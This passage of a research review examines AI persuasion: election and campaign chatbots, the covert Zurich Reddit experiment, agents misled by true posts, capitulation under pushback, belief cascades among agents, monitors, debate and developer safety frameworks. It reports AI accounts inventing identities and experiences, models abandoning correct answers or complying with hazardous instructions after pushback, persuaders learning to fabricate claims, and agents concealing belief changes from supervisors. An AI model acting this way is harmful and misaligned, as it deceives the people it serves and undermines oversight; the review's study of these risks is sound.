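An election is a better test of whether such an effect matters. Suppose half of the voters use one chatbot, and it moves 1% of those users from candidate B to candidate A. A gains half a point and B loses half a point, so the margin changes by one point. This would change the winner only if B would otherwise have won by less than one point. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, though they expect a smaller effect when voters already have strong views.

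It would also be hard to detect. An experiment like theirs would need about 37,000 people in its final survey, instead of 2,566, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift on a yes-or-no question.

### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit users without their knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,500 AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

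*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and the researchers posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their earlier posts.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. People objected to the secrecy, the profiling and the false identities, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the research paper was withdrawn, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The experiment had already finished before the backlash, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's timeline, although they write in their summary that the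 backlash halted it.

According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow ethical rules either.

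Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments:

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the user | 93.3% |
| Concedes or partly agrees | 72.6% |
| Cites an outside authority, such as a law or study | 74.8% |
| Claims personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the user's identity or claims one | 67.2% |
| Uses a vivid or memorable case to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |

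A language model has no job, childhood or illness, so the claims of personal experience were invented. Readers on an anonymous forum can look up a law that a comment cites, but they have almost no way to check a personal story. Only 3.9% of comments claimed formal credentials, which readers might have questioned.

Most human comments in earlier samples from the forum made no claim to authority. The AI comments also contained more disagreement and relied more on outside sources. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare human and AI comments from the same discussions, so some of these differences could be due to topic. They also did not test which features earned deltas or whether the cited sources supported the comments' claims.

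The experiment shows that AI can change the minds of people who aren't being paid. But it took place on a forum for people who want to hear counterarguments, where the AI didn't have to find an audience or get its attention. It therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can persuade people who haven't asked for an argument.

### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns for the November 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters who had not asked for an argument. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate who used them was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia.

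Few voters replied to the texts. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said 10% to 20% of people who respond exchange ten or more texts, which would mean 2,000 to 6,000 longer conversations. If 5% of those people stayed persuaded, as in Chen and colleagues' survey experiment, the 2.5 million texts would have gained 100 to 300 supporters. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

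These figures come from companies and campaigns, and nobody has published a randomised test of the texts' effect on votes. Campaigns also have other reasons to use the bots, such as finding out what voters want.

Much of the money went to AI-generated advertisements instead. Tadepalli puts this spending at $187 million or more, about 90% of it by Republicans. Deseret News (2026) describes one case in which the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, paid for a 40-second video that showed his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic candidate. AI made such advertisements easier to produce, but they do not answer a voter's objections, so we can learn little from their success or failure about how well AI persuades people in conversation.

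Other uses of AI were less visible to voters. Some Republican campaigns used simulated voters to predict how real ones would respond to advertisements, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026) of American political consultants, 38% named drafting proposals and internal material among AI's most valuable uses, and 16% named producing videos, graphics or advertising copy. If AI helps consultants choose better messages, it may help persuade voters who never use a chatbot.

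### Influence operations

Covert operations by foreign governments also struggle to get attention. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, which meant that none had gained a real audience. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts so that the posts would look popular.

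More recently, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they convinced anyone but has no measurement of their effect.

*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) lists other uses of generative AI around the 2024 American election, including attempted Russian interference and a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary. The robocall relied more on impersonation than on argument.

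Investigators find influence operations that reuse text, share infrastructure or behave oddly, so an operation that persuaded people without attracting notice would be missing from their reports. The reports are good evidence that many attempts fail, but weaker evidence that all do.

### Will the influence grow?

The sceptics mostly accept the laboratory results. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli makes a similar argument, and the covert experiment and the texting figures support both.

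Tadepalli's argument from the election result is weaker. He reasons that if AI advertising had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, polls taken after voters had seen the advertisements would already include much of their effect. A four-point polling error could also mask a one-point gain from AI, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without AI advertising.

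Those who expect more influence think the limits on reach are temporary. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* argues that cheap chatbots will let small campaigns offer personal conversations that once required large budgets and staff. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026), conclude that the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's persuasive ability.

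Linch doubts that AI has much persuasive effect in the world today but expects that to change, and in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) considers it reasonably likely that AI will soon exceed the best human persuaders. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such systems could influence a person's friends and nearly everything the person reads. An experiment with one chatbot and one topic would not measure that wider influence.

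These arguments tend to leave out people's resistance to persuasion. A more persuasive chatbot still has to get a reply to its first text. Cheaper chatbots would also be available to both sides, so voters might receive more messages and ignore more of them. Participants in Velez and colleagues' study liked the chatbot less even when its attempts to persuade them were brief and infrequent. The forecasts also concern systems that nobody has tested yet, so they can't be refuted by today's small effects or confirmed by today's laboratory results.

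The sceptics leave out influence that involves no visible campaign. People who ask a chatbot for advice have already given it their attention, and a slight slant in its answers could affect all of them at once. Without a comparable group of unaffected users, researchers would find it hard to separate a gradual change in opinion from the effects of news, prices or a popular candidate.

Parties may also be able to influence chatbots' answers without the companies' help. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a study in which chatbots presented the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. The study suggested that models are more likely to reproduce an argument well if a party makes it consistently across its campaign material, official records and news coverage. An experiment like Velez and colleagues' would not detect this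 influence, because the control group's chatbot would have learned from the same material.

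## Can AI agents be argued into false beliefs?

People increasingly leave their reading to AI agents, which are language models that can search, use other software and act for a user. Anyone who posts online can therefore reach these users by publishing material that an agent will read. Grok Bot, for example, searches posts on X and pieces together what is happening, and Reddit's AI search summarises discussions. Someone who misleads the agent may also mislead a user who never sees the original posts.

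The Mill Street resident might ask her own assistant to read several hundred posts about street closures and tell her whether the closures help shops. She would get back one paragraph, and it would be hard to tell which parts came from the posts and which the assistant had inferred.

### What counts as a model's belief

Saying that the assistant "believes" closures help shops could mean that it answers yes when asked, that it gives "yes" a high probability, or that it acts as if closures help, perhaps by drafting her a letter in support of the plan. Researchers measure all three, and the measures sometimes give different results.

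A model can reject an argument in words even though its answer has changed. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, therefore ignored what models wrote in reply to a persuader. After each persuasive message they put the original yes-or-no question separately and read off the probability of each answer. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses a finer measure, a question with seven options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities that the model gives to the options, its belief is

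b = (0 × p₁ + 1 × p₂ + … + 6 × p₇) / 6

A model that splits its probability evenly between the fifth and sixth options scores 0.75. The measure can detect shifts too small to change the model's most likely answer.

In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about a controversial subject, such as online privacy, and then gave them an unrelated task. Agents exposed to the argument spent 56% longer on web research than a baseline group and visited 16.3% more sites. But the agents that changed their stated opinions most readily were not reliably the ones whose behaviour changed most. Some of those opinions were also easy to change without a persuasion tactic. Llama 3.1 8B adopted and kept a new opinion in 87% of trials in a baseline condition with no tactic, more often than with any of the five tactics.

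Models may also give in more easily when they act than when they talk. In *SayDo* (2026), users pushed back after models had refused a hazardous instruction. The models then complied in 10% of cases in a chat, but in 22% when controlling a robot. OpenAI's GPT models never complied in 1,131 such episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 did in about a quarter of its robot-control episodes. These figures measure compliance rather than belief, since a model can comply without changing its view of any fact.

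### True posts and unsupported rumours

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, published in November 2026, Jinwei Hu and colleagues tested whether true posts could lead agents to accept rumours that the posts did not support. They used 1,090 Twitter rumours about six news events, including the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings crash. For each one, they arranged true fragments of reporting so that the posts suggested the rumour without stating it as fact.

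The agent first read the posts and reported what it thought had happened and how sure it was. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B, at 55.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 42.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the newest model in the test, so current models may do better, though one model is weak evidence for a trend.

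The posts themselves caused most of this. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 5.8% of the rumours true without the posts and 57.2% with them.

One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, had been the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death. An agent with a stated confidence of 0.92 in its account accepted the rumour, but the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. Reporters would have mentioned his presence and death whether or not he was the first victim, so the posts were weak evidence for the rumour.

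Hu and colleagues call this error narrative overfitting. The agent supplies a link that turns separate facts into a story, then treats the link as something it has read. A fact-checker who checked each post separately would find nothing wrong, as with the company's eight successful trials. Telling agents to reason step by step raised acceptance of the false conclusion by 3 and 7 points in the two models tested, perhaps because longer reasoning gave them more room to elaborate the story.

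### Why votes and a judge did not help

Five copies of a model then read the same posts and voted. The majority still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models.

Voting works when each voter is usually right and the voters make different mistakes. Here most voters were usually wrong. If five independent voters each accepted a rumour with probability 0.7, the majority would accept it 84% of the time, so voting would increase the error rate. The copies were not independent either, since they had all read the same posts and tended to draw the same inference. The resident might therefore mistake agreement among five assistants for confirmation from five separate sources.

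Hu and colleagues also gave the posts and all five reports to another model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, which acted as a judge and accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. The reports contained explanations but no new evidence, and a fluent explanation can make an inference look settled. DeepSeek-R1-14B had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as an ordinary reader, so a more resistant judge might have caught more of the errors.

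### Checking for direct support

Finding the posts that influence an agent most is not enough to catch such errors, because influence alone can't separate good evidence from a misleading hint. Removing the most influential post reversed more verdicts than removing a random one (15.5% against 4.8%), but models reacted in much the same way to posts that really did establish a conclusion.

Hu and colleagues therefore built the Grounded Monitor, which checks support instead. A separate model decides whether each post would establish the claim on its own if accurate, merely suggests it, counts against it, or has no bearing on it. The monitor then calculates how strongly the posts promote the claim:

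promotion = (establishing + suggesting − opposing posts) / (half of all posts, rounded up)

Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The alarm goes off if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim.

Suppose the resident's assistant reads seven posts and considers the claim that a street closure drove a bakery out of business. Four posts suggest it, for instance by mentioning that the bakery shut two months after the street closed. One counts against it, and two are irrelevant. Promotion is (0 + 4 − 1) / 4, or 0.75, so the alarm goes off. It would not go off if one of the posts were an accurate notice from the baker blaming the closure.

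When the alarm went off, agents received a warning and could answer "uncertain". Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models and two versions of the test. Accuracy here means accepting true claims and not accepting rumours.

Despite that improvement, the test gives little reason to think that the monitor made agents much better at telling true claims from rumours, though it did make them more cautious. Agents without the monitor could answer only "true" or "false", while monitored agents had a further option, which may account for part of the gain. Of the 238 claims, 158 were rumours, so an agent that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. The monitored agents scored 68% to 77% in the version with fictional names, and less in the version with real ones. For 61% of the true claims, the monitor found no post that established the claim, because it examines posts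 one at a time and misses conclusions that follow from several together.

### Giving up correct answers

A persuader may not need evidence. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked three models a set of questions and replied to their answers with "You are wrong!"

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 49 | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 114 | 23% |
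| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 166 | 8% |

The challenge also led each model to correct 11 wrong answers, but this benefit was far smaller than the harm to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A milder challenge has much less effect. According to *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude and GPT models kept at least 98% of their correct answers to answerable questions when a user merely questioned those answers. They abandoned correct responses more often on questions that had no answer, where GPT replaced 10% to 14% of them with incorrect ones.

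Smaller models can lose a lot from being challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 42% of the time under pressure, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only about 13% of the time. If a model is right with probability a, pressure improves its accuracy only when

0.13 × (1 − a) > 0.42 × a

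which requires a to be below about 0.24. The pressure that worked best on one model was among the least effective on the other, so a test on one model is a poor guide to the next.

Sustained argument can change a model's accuracy more than a single objection can, for better or worse. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 55.9% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Its score fell to 27.3% after three rounds of misleading persuasion and rose to 93.5% after three rounds of persuasion towards the right answers. GPT-4o therefore gave up 51% of its right answers in the first case and corrected 85% of its wrong ones in the second. A model that ignored every argument would keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so a test of resistance should also measure how well a model accepts corrections.

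Huang and colleagues exposed six models to up to four rounds of persuasive misinformation. The models did worst on medical questions, where they kept the right answer only 18.0% of the time on average when no extra tactics were used, compared with 43.5% for general factual questions. Larger models were not always harder to persuade. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted on 49.3% of questions, and the 72-billion-parameter version on 32.5%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models, and those that reason before answering, were harder to persuade. Both results could be true of the models tested, so size is at best a rough guide to how well a model resists persuasion.

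Testing a model in one long conversation may make it look more resistant than it is. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, found that a model that has rejected a false claim often keeps rejecting it, largely to stay consistent. When Cai erased the model's memory between attempts, simple strategies succeeded on 96% of 50 items. An assistant that starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones would have the same weakness.

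### Confidence and training as defences

Huang and colleagues found that asking models how confident they were made them give way sooner. For models that reason at length before answering, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between confidence and correctness, so their confidence is a poor guide to when they should stand firm. A defence that relied on the models' confidence failed, and random confidence figures worked better than the real ones.

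Huang and colleagues trained models on examples of their own failures, which helped some of them. After training, GPT-4o-mini resisted misinformation in 98.6% of cases and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models remained below 14%. These scores count only whether misinformation overturned a right answer, not whether the trained models would still accept a correction, so a model that rejected every challenge would also score well.

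### How persuasion spreads between agents

Agents also read one another's work, so one agent's error can reach others that never encountered the original persuader. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) describes 4,400 simulated discussions of policy statements in networks of 18 to 42 agents. In each of ten rounds, agents read a short feed, posted or reacted to posts, and answered the seven-option question.

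With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. When a second persuader argued the other side, many agents wavered, and average opinion ended close to the underlying model's answer without any discussion. People who set up a debate between agents to get a neutral verdict may therefore get the model's default opinion instead.

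In these two-sided contests, agents that saw more posts from a persuader moved further towards it, by roughly 0.16 to 0.32 over the ten rounds. Posts that ordinary agents had passed on added about 0.02 to 0.05 for the persuader arguing against the statement. The researchers didn't assign posts at random, so these associations may not be causal. With a single persuader, the number of its posts an agent saw hardly predicted how far the agent moved. Something other than the posts, such as a general readiness to agree, may have moved many of these agents.

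The agents rarely said that they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages announced a reversal, and 12.4% announced a softening of their position. A supervisor who read the messages without questioning the agents separately would have missed most of the changes in belief.

### Agreeable agents and bad arguments

The clearest sign of this readiness to agree comes from *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), in which 140 agents debated whether the ship of Theseus stays the same ship after every plank has been replaced. When opinions were evenly spread or sharply divided at the start, the agents ended up agreeing with the statement under discussion, whether the statement was that the ship was the same or that it was different. Only Llama agents failed to reach agreement, and only when most of them strongly disagreed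 with the statement at the start.

The agents' arguments were often fallacious. Typically, almost half of the persuaders' statements gave reasons that weren't relevant to the conclusion, and others appealed to authority or emotion. In the evenly spread debates, Llama agents changed their opinion after 72% to 75% of fallacious arguments. A fallacy did little to stop an argument from persuading these agents, but they accepted nearly everything at high rates, so this doesn't show that fallacies persuade better than sound arguments.

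Instructions can make agents more or less agreeable, as Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, demonstrated. They wrote beliefs into each agent's prompt with a strength from 1 to 5, and modelled the effect of an argument as

new strength = old strength + open-mindedness × force of the argument

where open-mindedness runs from 0 to 1. An argument with a force of −3 would reduce a belief of strength 4 to 1 in a fully open-minded agent, and to 2.5 in one with an open-mindedness of 0.5. The equation makes no distinction between good and bad arguments, and neither did the agents' openness. Those told to be open-minded more often gave up mistaken views for better ones, and also more often gave up good views for worse. Agents also tended to adopt the opinion of a group that outnumbered them, and the size of the group affected how often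 they did so.

### Could someone steer a population's beliefs?

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinated agents could deliberately steer the beliefs of a whole population. An operator can decide how many agents take part, what they argue and when, whereas human campaigners tire, lose interest and drift off message. The position paper supports its argument with simulations in which 80 AI agents joined 200 simulated Reddit users and argued against the majority.

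Opposition to capitalism rose from 2.0% to 35.2% and opposition to abortion from 7.5% to 20.0%, but opposition to feminism rose only from 0% to 0.5%. He and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker consensus on capitalism. That explanation fits the figures poorly, because without the AI agents more of the simulated users favoured capitalism (89.4%) than feminism (79.5%). "Programmable" is too strong a word when the same 80 agents can shift opposition by 33 points on one subject and half a point on another, and nobody can say in advance which.

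When the AI agents left early, opinion returned almost to where it would have been without them, but when they left after 30 of the 50 rounds, a shift of about 5.5 points remained. Reach also mattered a great deal, as a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% in a population of 50.

### Do simulated agents behave like people?

The 200 Reddit users were themselves language models, with opinions based on real users' histories. He and colleagues found that the models reproduced the users' starting positions and later changes of opinion fairly well, but this doesn't establish that the models would respond to a coordinated campaign as the real users would. *Belief Cascades* has no comparison with human data.

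There are good reasons to expect simulated people to respond differently from real ones. Language models agree too readily, and in an earlier experiment simple repetition moved simulated people more than GPT-5's arguments did. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) points to another distortion in models that answer surveys in place of people, which would matter in any simulation of hostile or dishonest users. Perfectly rational targets are no better as substitutes for people. In the persuasion game that o3 played, Moore and colleagues found that people acting on their own values often chose the persuader's proposal when a rational program given the same facts would not have.

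A persuader trained on AI targets may learn tactics that work less well on people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models only to shift the beliefs of other models. Against stubborn targets, the persuaders went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. In the experiments with people, extra falsehoods did not clearly make the models more persuasive, so the increase may partly reflect what works on a language model.

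These experiments need no human comparison, though, when the concern is systems in which agents read, vote and report to one another, because the agents are the real subjects. The main doubt for such systems is whether results from older and smaller models still hold. The simulations deserve much less trust as forecasts of public opinion. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had little or no effect on real voters, while the simulated campaigns moved their populations by up to 33 points. The simulated campaigns were far more intensive, but nobody has shown how much of the gap comes from that and how much from a more agreeable audience.

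## How can misleading argument by AI be detected and limited?

The Grounded Monitor checks only for conclusions that no post directly supports. Other kinds of misleading argument need other checks, because a check that exposes lies may miss omissions.

### Four checks on one answer

Suppose the Mill Street resident asks whether the closure will hurt the shops, and the council's chatbot replies:

> The council surveyed every trader on Mill Street. In the neighbouring town, four cafés have opened since its main street closed to cars. Traders elsewhere have seen strong results, although the effect on takings next door is still unclear.

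This short answer contains a false claim, selected evidence, a vague claim and feigned uncertainty. A different check exposes each one:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The council surveyed every trader | Compare the claim with the survey records | The survey reached 22 of 60 traders |
| Four cafés have opened | Compare it with the full list of openings and closures | Nine other shops have shut |
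| Traders elsewhere have seen strong results | Ask which traders, and how large a rise counts as strong | Takings rose 2% in one town |
| The effect on takings is unclear | Ask the same model for a probability in a fresh conversation, with the same report | It gives a fall in takings a probability of 0.95 |

A fact-checker might object only to the claim about the survey, since the rest is true or at least defensible. A model told to make only accurate claims can still mislead with claims like these, which is how GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories under that instruction.

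To check whether a chatbot has left out evidence, someone needs the full evidence. A tester who can read the chatbot's input has it, and the resident would too if the council published its report. Otherwise, she can ask how many shops have shut, or ask another chatbot for the best evidence against the closure, but she won't know what is still missing.

She can ask the chatbot for numbers on her own. It is best to decide first how large a rise would matter to her, say 5%, because otherwise the chatbot can call any figure "strong". The figure may be false, but a fact-checker can test it. Comparing the chatbot's stated confidence with its elicited confidence is harder for her, because both must come from the same model given the same input.

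Programs could run these checks on many conversations at once, and formal verification of dialogues is one proposed method. False alarms would be a problem at that scale. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers leave out something important, and a program flags 90% of those but also 20% of the fair answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 45 misleading ones and 190 fair ones, so about four in five flags would be false alarms. A company that blocked every flagged answer would mostly block fair ones, so the flags would be more useful for choosing which conversations a person should review.

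### When rivals bring out the facts

An opponent with the right information can do much of this checking. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but not fake it. A sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need competition, because she can infer that a party who stays silent is withholding unfavorable evidence. For other listeners, competition is generally not enough, but it can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

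A hypothetical patient counts every trial she hears about and never wonders whether any are missing. After the company's chatbot tells her about its eight successful trials, her credence that the treatment works is 0.96. If a competitor's chatbot then tells her about the twelve failed trials, her credence falls to 0.165, which is what the full record supports. She reaches it without knowing how either chatbot chose its evidence.

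That protection depends on what the second speaker knows and whether it has a reason to withhold it. If the competitor has found only six of the failures, her credence stops at 0.69. If the second chatbot belongs to a clinic that also sells the treatment, she may not hear about any failures.

### Experiments with AI debaters

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. The proposal relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

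*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. One likely reason for the difference is that a hidden text gives the debaters real evidence to reveal, as Milgrom and Roberts' theory requires.

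Later researchers paid more attention to what judges already believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims after either a debate or a session with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. Both groups judged claims more accurately after a debate, though people with mainstream views benefited more. When the single adviser argued against the initial belief of people with mainstream views, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

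Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and several AI judges on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. The AI judges in this table had no beliefs assigned to them:

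| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is encouraging, but some of it may be due to chance, because they started below the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 90 judges, their final score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Accuracy in this larger sample is 61.3%, and among the judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right.

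Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When groups voted after reading a debate, the majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The results for AI judges are a reason to keep people in the process. When Carro and colleagues tested judges without assigned beliefs, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and significantly reduced Gemma's. The four other commercial models showed no significant change, although Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell. However, Gemma is a very small model, and all these judges are older than the best current systems.

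In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of AI judges worked better when they contained different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from three companies, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. The mixed panels also had assigned personalities, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers also told each judge what to believe about the topic, so a judge that kept a wrong answer may have been following its instructions.

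### Labels and warnings

Many policy proposals would require labels on AI-written messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read a message about a policy that was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a person, or not labelled. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of people who saw a label believed it, but labels had no significant effect on how much participants changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

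Some earlier research seems to contradict this. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But an argument can change readers' minds even if they judge it unpersuasive. In another study in the review, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice.

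Labelling an argument as AI-written does little to help readers evaluate it. The patient erred because she didn't know that twelve trials had failed, and a "written by AI" label would not have told her. Orchinik and Rand's warning instead explained how a model might mislead people, and it roughly halved the change in attitudes. Other results from 2025 and 2026 also support measures that address the content, such as rebuttals of specific claims or feedback on whether an adviser was right.

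General warnings also do harm if they make people discount good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose a misleading conversation would move the resident 10 points away from the truth and an accurate one would move her 10 points towards it. A warning that halved both effects would help her only if she had more misleading conversations than accurate ones. A warning about a particular omission would avoid this problem, but someone has to find the omission first.

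### How developers test for manipulation

Developers can test a model's persuasiveness before they release it. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the procedure used in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants rate their attitudes and get a chance to act on their new views. The researchers then survey them and explain what the study was about.

Measuring behaviour matters because Google DeepMind's threshold for severe risk covers behaviour as well as beliefs. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the threshold in September 2025 with the third version of its safety rules, and the company kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety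 Framework* (2026).

This definition doesn't require false statements, so a model that misled people with selected facts could meet it. It also contains no number, so a 9-point shift in a paid experiment might or might not count as substantial. Google DeepMind decides which contexts are high-stakes. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says that research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

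The company sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach this level. The company can still publicly release a model that reaches it if reviewers judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and a written safety case supports that judgement. The reviewers may take into account that competitors' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This is sensible when a release would add little risk, but if several companies reasoned this way, each could use the others' releases to justify its own.

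Google DeepMind recommends securing models capable of harmful manipulation against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it recommends stronger measures for models that could speed up AI research. It reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover biological and other weapons, and AI systems that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the lower thresholds but criticised the company's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

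### OpenAI's change of approach

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI said that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and that it has safeguards to enforce this.

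Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of risks for further research (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it under its other policies.

There is a case for OpenAI's decision, since AI persuasion has small effects outside experiments and so looks less urgent than help with building a biological weapon. But a rule against certain uses of a model doesn't measure how much damage people could do if they broke it, which is the purpose of a capability test. A ban on political manipulation also doesn't cover a company that misleads patients about its treatment.

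Models don't always follow such rules either. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against developers' published specifications. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification on 79% of measures on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The main scores come from models judging their own answers, and GPT-4.1 is now old, so these results are only a reason to test newer models.

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around five values, two of which relate directly to misleading argument. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty and transparency, requires a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts. The other, supporting human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

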